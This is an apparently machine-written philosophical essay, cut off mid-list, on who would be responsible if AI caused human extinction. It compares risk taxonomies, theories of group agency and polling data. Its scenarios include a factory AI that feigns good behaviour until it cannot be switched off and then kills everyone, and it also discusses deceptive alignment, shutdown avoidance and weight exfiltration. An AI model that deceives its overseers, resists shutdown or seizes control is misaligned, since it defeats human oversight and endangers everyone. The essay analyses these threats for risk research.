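# Attributing AI-Caused Human Extinction: Misuse, Misalignment and Gradual Disempowerment

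## Three ways AI could end humanity and three senses of attribution

Writers on AI have described three main routes by which it could lead to human extinction. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to kill everyone. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and kills everyone in pursuit of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the third route, in which humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power.

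Misuse, misalignment and gradual disempowerment could each end in human extinction, but "who did it?" has a different answer for each, and for gradual disempowerment it may have no answer at all. The question can also mean whose conduct helped cause the deaths, whose act the killing was, or who deserves blame for it. Even in an ordinary car crash, each of these can have a different answer.

### Three short stories

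Suppose a few dozen people believe that the Earth would be better off without humans. They obtain a very capable AI system, tell it to kill everyone, and give it money and freedom to act. The system draws up a plan, carries out the parts it can manage alone, and directs the group's members in the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Misuse also need not require much autonomy from the system, since the users supply the purpose and can do the physical work themselves.

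Now suppose a company trains a system to run its factories, rewarding it whenever output rises. The engineers want a diligent manager, but the training produces a system that pursues only output. For years nobody can tell the difference, because the system can best pursue that goal by behaving well while people can still switch it off. The company gives it control of more factories, then power stations. Once nobody can switch it off, it kills the people who might interfere, and then everyone else, because it can use the land their fields and houses occupy. No one asked for this, and the system need not hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain such behaviour by instrumental value, meaning that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system with its task even if none of them is a final goal. They add that whether a capable system seeks power depends on the system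 and the constraints around it.

In the last scenario, humanity dies out although no human or AI sets out to kill anyone. A haulage firm replaces its dispatchers with AI because a competitor that has already done so is undercutting it. Banks follow, then ministries and police forces. Wages fall. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits, and the citizens who used to fund them lose their influence. Many people live comfortably for a generation on dividends and state payments. But AI-run businesses also want land, energy and raw materials, and they can outbid farmers. Food prices rise, the companies that used to grow and ship food switch to customers who pay more, and eventually people can no longer feed themselves, even though measured output is still growing. Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures behind these steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic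 AI Risks* (2025) gives a shorter version in a flowchart that runs from widespread AI use through job losses to people who cannot pay for what they need to survive. It treats the process as unintentional, with no single agent behind it and no single event that defines it.

The last of these stories is the easiest to doubt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios in general show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in them always makes matters worse, whereas people who see a technology coming usually argue about it, organise and sometimes divert it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping opinion, so the institutions that might resist come under the same pressure. This is plausible, but if people fight the change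 and lose, somebody has beaten them, perhaps on purpose, and it becomes harder to describe the outcome as one that nobody chose.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Much of the literature on AI risk concerns existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the World Economic Forum (2020), counted both extinction and an irrevocable collapse of civilization among the threats to humanity's entire future. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the category into three endpoints: biological extinction; irreversible collapse, in which people may live on but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and even prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over civilization's direction,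 with no realistic way of regaining it.

In their notation, an existential catastrophe E is the union of these events, E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency. The probability of extinction, P(E_bio), therefore cannot exceed P(E) and may be much smaller. Ord's estimate of about one in ten for unaligned AI over the coming century is for existential catastrophe, so it gives little more than an upper bound on his estimate for extinction by that route.

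Extinction also needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are geographically dispersed, that they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and that a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors. Even if the survivors were too few to reproduce, the species would not yet be extinct. An account of how AI wrecks the world's institutions therefore also has to explain what happens to the people who never relied on them much. A murderous sect or a misaligned system could search for those people, but market competition involves no such search. For gradual disempowerment to end in extinction, the competition for land and energy has to reach every subsistence farmer.

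Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but say only that extinction could plausibly follow. They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction, and even then some people might survive indefinitely, like the industrially farmed cattle to which Kulveit and colleagues compare them.

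Whether every kind of disempowerment counts as "existential" is also open to dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment that might figure in arguments about power-seeking AI and holds that many of these could fall well short of existential catastrophe. A claim that AI will disempower humanity therefore doesn't by itself imply that anyone dies.

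Whether humanity has gone extinct also depends on what counts as human. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of human brains and with much the same psychology. Some people would say that humanity had survived, though on the biological definition it would be extinct. Mogensen observes that such cases matter less the nearer the date under discussion, because the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would then probably coincide with the extinction of humanity on any richer definition. The three stories above leave no such successors, unless one counts the AI systems themselves.

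### Cause, author and blame

In *Maloney v. Rath*, Chief Justice Traynor (1968) set out the facts of a car crash for the Supreme Court of California. Kathleen Maloney was stopped in a left-turn lane, waiting for the light to change, when Ramona Rath turned into the lane behind her. Rath stepped on the brake pedal, but the brakes failed and the cars collided. About three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled Rath's brakes and installed a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against the right front wheel until the hose burst. He saw the car again two weeks before the crash, after another collision, but did nothing to the brakes. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic would have noticed the fault.

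Causal attribution means identifying whose acts or omissions helped bring about an outcome. Rath is a cause of the crash because she drove the car that hit Maloney's. The mechanic contributed both through what he did to the hose and through what he later did not do. Strictly speaking, Maloney is also a cause, because he had stopped at that spot. Lists of causes grow quickly, so being on one does little to single anyone out.

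Authorship is narrower. Something is an agent's deed when the agent's own aims and choices explain it. Rath was trying to stop, and the mechanic, as far as anyone knows, was trying to mend a car. Neither meant to cause a collision, so the crash had several causes but no author. If the mechanic had fitted the hose intending it to burst, the crash would have been his deed, even with Rath at the wheel and the mechanic miles away.

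A person is blameworthy if they are a fit target of moral blame, which requires control and some knowledge of what they are doing. Rath had neither. The mechanic had enough of both to deserve some blame for careless work, although he was not the author of the crash. Someone can also be the author of a crash without being blameworthy. Suppose a deluded man cuts the hose because he is convinced that the car is about to attack his family. He wants the crash, and his aims explain it, but he understands so little of what he is doing that blame seems out of place.

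The court held Rath liable even though it found that she had not been negligent. Traynor reasoned that a car owner may hire a mechanic but cannot pass on the legal duty to maintain the brakes with reasonable care, so that an injured person can recover from the person whose activity caused the harm. This kind of liability determines who pays. It is a poor guide to blame even in traffic cases, and it has little use after an extinction, when no one is left to compensate.

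A companion case raised a different difficulty, because somebody had botched a repair but nobody could say who. A brake line had failed where it had once been soldered, in what an expert witness called a "very amateurish" way, and the Supreme Court of California noted that there was no evidence of who had done the soldering or when. With a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, it would be easy to confuse not knowing the author or culprit with there being none.

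The sect that orders the killing seems to be a cause, the author and the culprit, though the people who built and sold the system are also causes. The factory system's engineers are among the causes and may well have been careless, but the aims that explain the killing are the machine's, and whether a machine can deserve blame is a hard question. In the world that starves, the causes include almost everyone who ever bought the cheaper service, and hardly any of them were trying to do more than save money. One could still call that extinction self-inflicted, meaning that humanity was its author, but what it takes for that to be true is disputed.

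### Why anyone asks

On some views of what makes extinction bad, there is little point in asking who caused it, since everyone is dead either way. The philosopher Émile Torres sorts these views into three families. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of how people die, that is, the suffering and the lives cut short. On these views, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and the species died out painlessly. Further-loss views add what is lost afterwards, such as future lives, science and art, or projects that generations have handed down. Mogensen explains their appeal by noting that billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly, and that extinction changes whether others survive them. Pro-extinctionist views hold that humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, though nearly all who defend them reject killing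 as a means. As accounts of how bad the outcome is, none of these families gives weight to the killer's identity, so two extinctions with the same suffering and the same lost future are equally bad whether a sect, a machine or a market caused them.

In accounts based on virtue or responsibility, it also matters who caused the extinction. Bryan (2025), in *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction*, proposes that thinking about character should supplement the usual reasoning from duties and consequences in decisions that bear on extinction. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, applies virtue to humanity as a whole. He starts from a passage in which Ord treats humanity as a group agent, able to form aims and act on them, with its own virtues and vices such as patience or imprudence. If that is right, dying out through its own recklessness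 would show a failing in humanity that being killed by an asteroid would not. Ord himself concedes in his World Economic Forum article that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but Sandberg argues that it already shows collective agency and might, perhaps only in the future, count as a truly autonomous agent. He is less sure about markets, because their results come about without any joint aim among the traders, and on two of the three accounts of group virtue he considers, a market has no virtues. Someone who accepts those accounts could find a vice in humanity if it built a machine it could not control, but would struggle to find one if people starved because market prices put grain out of reach.

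## How risk researchers classify AI catastrophes by actor and intent

Researchers mostly classify AI risks to help prevent them, and few set out to assign blame. But classifying catastrophes by who acted and whether they meant harm also partly attributes those catastrophes to someone or something. Four of the main schemes differ in their attributions, most sharply when an AI kills people against its makers' wishes.

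### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse risks, which came from people using AI unethically or maliciously, and accident risks, which came from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Accident risks included those from misaligned systems, though some researchers object to calling what such systems do an "accident". Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm. It also assumes a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently.

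They proposed adding a structural perspective for the many situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made a slope steep enough for an avalanche than what set the avalanche off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. According to a prominent account that historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring about a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty.

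Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a purely structural catastrophe, no single person's act passes this test, because the catastrophe would have happened without it.

A structural explanation doesn't rule out the other two. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that an apparent technical accident can have structural causes. That seems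 right, but the engineers still chose to switch off the brake, even if the pressure on them explains why.

### Sorting by the people who built the system

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) explicitly bases its taxonomy on accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. It uses fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering in which the branches cover every logical possibility. The tree starts with any society-scale harm that AI technology precipitates and classifies it using five questions.

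1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one of the paper's stories, a company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters, and the text leaks onto the internet.
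3. Did they expect the technology to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant, say, gets more positive feedback when it makes users nervous about one another, and after some years a large part of the population has become distrustful.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, in which the creators let harm happen as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit.
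5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization; if so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

From the second question on, the answers depend mostly on what the creators expected and intended. This is close to what one would need to know to blame them, and it separates a company that was merely surprised from one that didn't care. But all five questions are about people, not the AI's own aims, so no branch can attribute the harm to the AI itself. If a single company's system kills for its own ends, the tree classifies it only as a product that turned out worse than its makers expected. Critch and Russell do discuss an AI's aims elsewhere in the paper. They note that a system can have an incentive to stop its user from switching it off, and in their Production Web story, automated companies come to trade in a closed loop and their objectives turn out to conflict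 with human survival.

This choice can be defended, because the taxonomy is meant to find risks and ways for policy to reduce them, and a government can regulate a company more easily than a machine's goals. But a tree that covers every case must describe every extinction by reference to the makers, and sometimes the description fits badly. For example, the tree has no branch for people who foresaw the danger, tried to avert it and failed. Critch and Russell open with the 2023 statement, signed by leading scientists and AI executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Suppose an executive believes that the company's own product carries this risk. The answer to the third question is then yes, and if the product kills everyone although nobody at the company wanted that, the extinction counts as wilful indifference, even if the company spent years trying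 to make the product safe.

The order of the questions also matters. If the creators were scattered, the harm is Type 1 regardless of what any of them knew or wanted. A thousand firms that each expected disaster and carried on would get the same label as a thousand firms that had no idea. Critch and Russell conclude that for Type 1 harms, there may be no single party that is primarily to blame. Many parties could still each deserve some of the blame.

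### Sorting by who meant harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups together risks that call for similar countermeasures. It classifies them by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person differs from defending against a hostile machine. In misuse, the user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody means harm and the AI does not know it is causing any, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The fourth category, structural risk, covers harms for which no single agent is at fault.

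Here, unlike in the decision tree, a machine can be the adversary. How far that makes it the author of the harm depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. An AI "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. It is enough that researchers could detect the reason in the system's internal activity, even if the system could not put it into words. A lending model that rejects applicants from minorities because of a learned bias is therefore misaligned, although it would be a stretch to say it has bad intent. If an AI jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, that counts as a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

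Many systems that are misaligned in this sense are not perpetrators of the harm they cause. Those in a narrower class, which Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, come much closer. Such a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows differs from what people want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. The factory system that behaved well until nobody could switch it off belongs in this class.

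Their test for structural risk is also counterfactual. A harm is structural if it arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no single change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have been enough to prevent it. Dafoe is one of the paper's authors, and the test turns the starting assumption of his 2019 article into a definition. Elsewhere the paper adds two conditions: no human or AI intends the harm, and it develops slowly enough that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract it. One example, for which the paper cites Kulveit and colleagues, is a gradual loss of control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities.

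The test alone does not show that no single agent is at fault. If two chemical plants on the same river each carelessly leak enough poison to kill the town downstream, both owners are plainly at fault, even though neither wants anyone dead and repairing only one plant would save nobody. The condition about time further weakens the inference, because the longer people could see a disaster coming and had the means to stop it, the harder it is to excuse them all.

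Shah and colleagues warn that their areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. They give no example of a risk the areas leave out, but there is an important one. If the sect in the first story had trained its own AI to kill everyone, the killing would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because both by definition involve acting against the developer's intent. It would not be a mistake, because the developer wanted it, and it would not be structural, because someone intended it. Critch and Russell's classification has two types that cover this case. The gap is understandable because the paper is a plan for what a developer can do. It sets structural risks aside for the same reason, since they often need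 new norms or institutions that no developer can supply alone.

### How the wider literature assigns causes

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain, gathers lists of AI risks like these into one database. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the decision tree paper, and 1,480 of the risks are coded by cause. For each, the researchers recorded which entity the source document presented as the main cause and whether the harm was intentional. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI, 38% to humans and 20% to "other". Intentional and unintentional harms each made up 35%, and the intent was unclear for the remaining 30%.

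The percentages describe what people have written, not how likely or severe the risks are. One person coded each risk, without a formal check that outsiders would have coded it the same way. The percentages still show how far writers on AI risk are from agreeing on who or what would be responsible.

The "other" code covers both risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI and risks whose cause was left vague in the original source. The second group probably accounts for much of the total. Risks coded "other" for both entity and intent make up at least 12% of everything coded, which is more than half of the 20%, and Slattery and colleagues remark that existing taxonomies rarely theorised human-AI interactions explicitly. The 20% is therefore not the share of AI risks for which nobody is responsible, because many of these risks were described without specifying who is.

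The repository also sorts risks by kind of harm, and three of its categories roughly match the three scenarios. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, humans are the named cause in 76% of cases, nearly always with intent. For AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, AI is the named cause in 74% of cases and humans in only 8%. For loss of human agency and autonomy, the most common code is "other", at 50%, with the rest split almost evenly between humans and AI, which makes it the category of the three where writers are least able or willing to name a cause. It only loosely matches gradual disempowerment, because it includes individuals who let a chatbot choose their career.

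Competition among AI developers is a standard example of a structural risk, because a firm that slows down may just lose its place to a rival. Yet 65% of the entries on competitive dynamics list humans as the cause, so many of their writers apparently see racing as a human action.

The two schemes also differ over what counts as intentional. The repository classifies a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a company that expects its product to damage society and sells it anyway for the profit causes the damage intentionally. Critch and Russell call the same company wilfully indifferent and reserve intent for those who want the AI to harm someone. Philosophers have long argued over whether a foreseen side effect is as much one's own doing as an intended result. The two schemes give opposite answers, with no discussion of the question.

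### The three scenarios under each scheme

The table shows the most natural category for the sect that orders the killing, the factory system that kills for output and the world where people can no longer buy food. The repository codes published risks rather than stories, so the entries in its row come from applying its code definitions to these stories.

| Scheme | The sect | The factory system | The starving world |
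|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structural |
| Critch and Russell | Type 5 if the sect counts as a creator; otherwise Type 2, 3 or 4 | Type 3, or Type 4 if the company expected a substantial risk | Type 1 |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse; the user is the adversary | Misalignment; the AI is the adversary | Structural; no single agent at fault |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | AI, intentional | Other, unintentional |

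The sect should be easy to classify, but the decision tree's questions are about a system's creators, and the sect's members obtained theirs from someone else. If the company that built the system meant no harm, a strict reading leads to Type 2, 3 or 4, and the paper lists "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" as an example of Type 2. The classification then depends only on the company's intent, even though the sect committed the murders. But in discussing Type 5, Critch and Russell imagine someone using a delivery drone algorithm to carry explosives, which suggests that whoever repurposes a system can count as its creator. On that reading, the sect's intent counts instead of the company's.

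The schemes differ most on the factory system. Calling its killing an accident directs attention to an engineer who could have been more careful. The decision tree classifies the case by what the company expected, while the other two schemes treat the machine itself as the culprit. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because cause, blame and authorship can fall to different parties. The real dispute is over whether a trained system has aims of its own. Someone who thinks it has only behaviour, which its makers shaped well or badly, will find the decision tree complete and will read "adversary" as a figure of speech.

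The schemes seem to classify the starving world the same way, but for different reasons, and a small change to the story would lead to different classifications. Suppose one company had sold all the AI that the haulage firms, banks and ministries used, while several rivals stood ready to replace it. The AI would then have a unified creator, so the case would no longer be Type 1, and its new type would depend on what the company expected. Shah and colleagues would still call it structural, because if the company had refused to sell, its customers would have bought from a rival. If there had been no rivals, a refusal might have prevented the famine, and the case would not count as structural either.

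## What would make an extinction self-inflicted

None of these four schemes has a category for humanity as a whole. The repository's code "human" covers both a lone terrorist and an entire industry, and the other schemes have categories for users, creators or firms. Yet people often say that humanity might destroy itself with AI, and they could say it about the sect, the factory system or the starving world. They might mean that some humans would do it, that most humans would contribute to it, or that humanity as a whole would do it, the way a company closes a plant or a state declares war.

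### Suicide, murder-suicide and negligence

The sect's crime seems more like murder than the suicide suggested by the phrase "humanity destroyed itself". In a suicide, the person who acts is also the person who dies, and intends to die. If the sect has forty members and dies along with everyone else, about one victim in 200 million chose to die, and the sect murdered the rest. Similarly, we wouldn't say that a family committed suicide if a man killed them and then himself.

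The sect's forty members carry out their own plan, so they do not act for humanity in the way a hand acts for a person signing a contract. The person signs, because the hand carries out what the person has decided. List (2019) makes a similar comparison in *Group Responsibility*: muscles and parts of the brain contribute to what a person does, but the agent is the whole person. People can likewise act for an organisation if they have a role in it. Managers and officials carry out its decisions, directors and owners authorise them, and founders design the procedures for making them. The sect's members have no such role in humanity.

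Fatal negligence is a better comparison for the starving world. A man who neglects his gas heater for years and dies of the fumes has caused his own death without meaning to. Likewise, billions of people who buy the cheaper service help cause the famine that kills them. But everyone knows that a neglected heater is dangerous, while a customer choosing a haulage firm can hardly foresee the end of farming. One customer's choice is also too small to make a difference by itself.

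The people who contributed to the extinction are also not quite the same as the people who died. The philosopher Virginia Held pointed out in 1970, in a passage that List quotes, that if an unorganised collection of people is responsible for something, each of them seems to be responsible too, because the collection is nothing more than those people. But the dead in the starving world include newborn babies and subsistence farmers who never bought anything from an AI-run business, so it would be more accurate to attribute the extinction to a great many people than to all of humanity.

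Held argued that the inference fails for an organised group, because such a group has a method of making decisions, and each member need not be responsible for what it decides. A state can declare war even though its citizens include infants and pacifists. Joel Feinberg's taxonomy of collective responsibility, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, likewise separates faults to which every member contributed from a collective fault that does not divide among the members. If humanity were an agent of this kind, it could literally destroy itself, even if some of the dead were innocent.

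### Is humanity an agent?

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit count a group as an agent in its own right if it meets the same conditions that a person, an animal or a machine would have to meet. It must have beliefs, meaning states that represent how things are, and goals, meaning states that represent how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List allows that even a thermostat can meet these conditions. To be open to blame, an agent must also have the knowledge and control that a blameworthy person needs, and it must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and let those judgments guide it.

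In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. On List's account, the company itself could deserve blame if it had procedures for gathering information, judging its options and acting on the result. He contrasts this with a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although nobody has done anything wrong. The pedestrians cannot make decisions as a group, so there is no agent beyond the individuals to blame.

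The pedestrians lack an organisational structure, meaning the rules, procedures and conventions people use to coordinate their decisions and actions (List and Koenig-Archibugi, *Can there be a global demos?*, 2009). Passengers in a subway carriage usually lack one too, though they could set one up.

Simply adding up what everybody thinks cannot replace a structure, as a well-known puzzle about a court with three judges shows. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did what the other side alleges, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. Every point therefore has a two-to-one majority, yet all three judges think that the defendant is not liable. He wins if the court votes on the verdict, but loses if it votes on each point and draws the conclusion from those votes.

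The judges' opinions alone do not determine what the court thinks. *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson, 2007) uses dilemmas of this kind against the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who holds that any set of people can count as an agent whose attitudes are just the sum of its members' attitudes. Similarly, even a perfect survey of everyone on Earth would not show what humanity had decided about AI, because humanity would not have made a decision.

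Humanity has no common procedure for deciding which AI systems to build or for stopping someone who builds the wrong one. The United Nations has procedures, but its members are states, and neither they nor the AI companies have given it authority over this decision. List's argument for believing in group agents also counts against treating humanity as one. He thinks we are entitled to believe in group agents when social science cannot explain events without them. One of his examples is Cold War models that treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players. Those models explained events without treating humanity as another player.

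Humanity might still become an agent. List and Koenig-Archibugi distinguish a population already organised as a state-like agent from one that could become so under conditions people could feasibly bring about. They regard all of humanity as a possible candidate, at least on global issues. That would fit Sandberg's suggestion that humanity might count as a truly autonomous agent only in the future.

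Humanity may lack control over AI even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. According to the paper, people can lose control by being unable to "come together" to choose goals at all. Since blame requires control, this makes it harder to blame humanity for what happens, though perhaps we can still blame people for never having come together.

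### Blame for failing to organise

In her 1970 article, Held argued that a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In her example, an injured person bleeds to death while several people, none of whom could rescue the victim alone, argue about how to help. They had no leader and no rule for settling disagreements, but Held thinks the group is still to blame because it should have settled on a way to decide. She does not extend this to every failure to act together, but she holds a random collection responsible for inaction when the right action is "obvious to the reasonable person" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass*, 2021). If it is equally obvious that people should organise to control dangerous AI, humanity might be at fault for never forming a collective agent that could have done so.

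The main objection is that only an agent can deserve blame, and Held's bystanders do not yet form one. David Copp argued that a collective cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the characteristics that collective action requires. Stanley Bates added that the groups in Held's examples already have at least an informal way of deciding, since they discuss what they might do together. If so, her examples tell us little about people who have no way of deciding together. Hans Bernhard Schmid agrees with Held. He argues that strangers can deserve blame if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, and that this knowledge, rather than organisation, is central to collective agency.

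Petersson takes a position between Held and her critics. Suppose someone is trapped under a girder that two people could lift together, and only two people know about the accident. If the two can't communicate, neither is to blame. If one of them refuses even to consider what they could do together, that person is individually to blame. But if both want to lift the girder and argue over whether to lift on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies, it is reasonable to blame the pair as a group, because each was thinking about what the pair could do.

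Petersson concludes that, by this standard, the whole population of a country will rarely if ever qualify for collective blame. In his example, a nation fails to overthrow its regime, but it would be absurd to blame those inhabitants who are illiterate shepherds and know nothing about how their society works or what they could achieve by organising.

That seems right for humanity too, although some groups within it look rather like the pair quarrelling over when to heave. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one because China might gain an advantage. If arguments like these went on until it was too late, the companies and governments involved might deserve collective blame, but a shepherd who had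 never heard of them would not.

Even if Held is right, her argument does not show that the bystanders killed the victim, because they did not injure him. In an extinction the bystanders are also the victims, so a closer comparison is a group of people who die in a burning house because they cannot agree on which exit to use. They may have been foolish, and perhaps some of them deserve blame, but they did not commit suicide.

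### The clearest case

Suppose everyone alive, after long discussion and with full knowledge of the consequences, freely decides to have no more children. They see this as something they are doing together. Those who are babies at the time agree when they grow up. A little over a century later, the last person dies of old age.

This extinction is about as self-inflicted as an extinction could be, and it doesn't require humanity to be a group agent. List distinguishes group agency from joint action, in which individuals carry out a shared plan, as when friends move a sofa downstairs. The individuals remain the agents, and because everybody agrees, they don't need a procedure for overruling anyone.

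Extinction through a universal choice not to have children differs from suicide because no one dies sooner than they otherwise would have. David Benatar, a pro-extinctionist philosopher, calls this a "dying-extinction" as opposed to a "killing-extinction". Universal agreement does not prove that the choice is right, however. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable.

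The shared intention matters too. If all eight billion people chose to stay childless because housing was expensive, humanity would die out without anyone having chosen extinction.

An extinction could be public and affect everyone alike, yet happen without people's consent. For example, a world government might put a contraceptive in every water supply and announce it, but leave nobody able to avoid drinking the water. The officials' aims would then explain the extinction, and everybody else would be their victim. A case in which an AI persuaded people to die out would be harder to judge, because they would consent, but only after the AI had shaped their opinions.

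Now suppose that most people consent, but not all. 99% want humanity to end, while the other 1%, about 80 million people, want children. Humanity will survive unless the majority forcibly stops them, and doing so would treat them as the officials treated everyone. Within a state, a majority can often bind a minority because both accept a common procedure. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure, and it is doubtful that any vote could entitle a majority to sterilise the rest.

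Humanity could die out by choosing not to have children only if almost everyone cooperated, since a few thousand dissenters could keep the species going. Killing everyone doesn't require the victims' cooperation, so if AI makes such killing easier, fewer people would have to agree for humanity to die out.

In the last case, everyone agrees to the act but nobody knows what it will do. Everyone gladly takes a drug that prevents dementia, and it permanently sterilises them all. Human choices caused the extinction, but nobody agreed to go extinct. It was an accident if no test could have revealed the effect, and the result of negligence if the manufacturer skipped the tests. But if the label had warned of a one-in-ten chance that the drug would sterilise everyone, and people had taken it anyway, we might say that they chose extinction, or at least chose to risk it.

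### Does a worried public choose the danger?

Many Americans already seem aware that AI could be dangerous. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Meanwhile, companies keep developing AI. If it did kill everyone, could one say that the public had seen the danger and accepted it?

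Saying so would confuse worrying about extinction with consenting to it, and both with having the power to stop it. Even the worry is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because people can worry about something they think unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That answer is much closer to foreseeing extinction, and far fewer people gave it than expressed worry.

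However, most respondents to the Quinnipiac survey wanted more caution, which suggests they have not consented to an extinction caused by AI development. In the survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of respondents to the same survey put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation.

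Whether going along with AI development counts as agreeing to it depends on whether people can refuse. According to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, most Americans say they have little or no control over the use of AI in their lives. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% have little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. These are people's impressions, and they may underestimate their power, since they can vote.

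Jain's poll contains the best evidence for blaming the public. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. This is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that everyone may die. But someone struggling to pay the rent may worry about AI without ranking it in their top two, and one vote rarely decides an election. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters also preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. At most, many voters have not pushed very hard for something they want. They might deserve a little blame for that, but they would not have chosen extinction.

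Besides, Americans make up only about 4% of humanity. Nearly everyone else has no vote in American elections, though they would die too.

### Four questions for any scenario

In the unanimous case, humans caused the extinction and intended it, everyone affected agreed to it, and no non-human agent planned it. Other scenarios can fail to meet one or more of these four conditions, and a separate question can test for each.

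1. Was a human act a cause? If AI causes the extinction, the answer is almost certainly yes, because people built the AI. This sets it apart from an asteroid strike but does little to identify an author.
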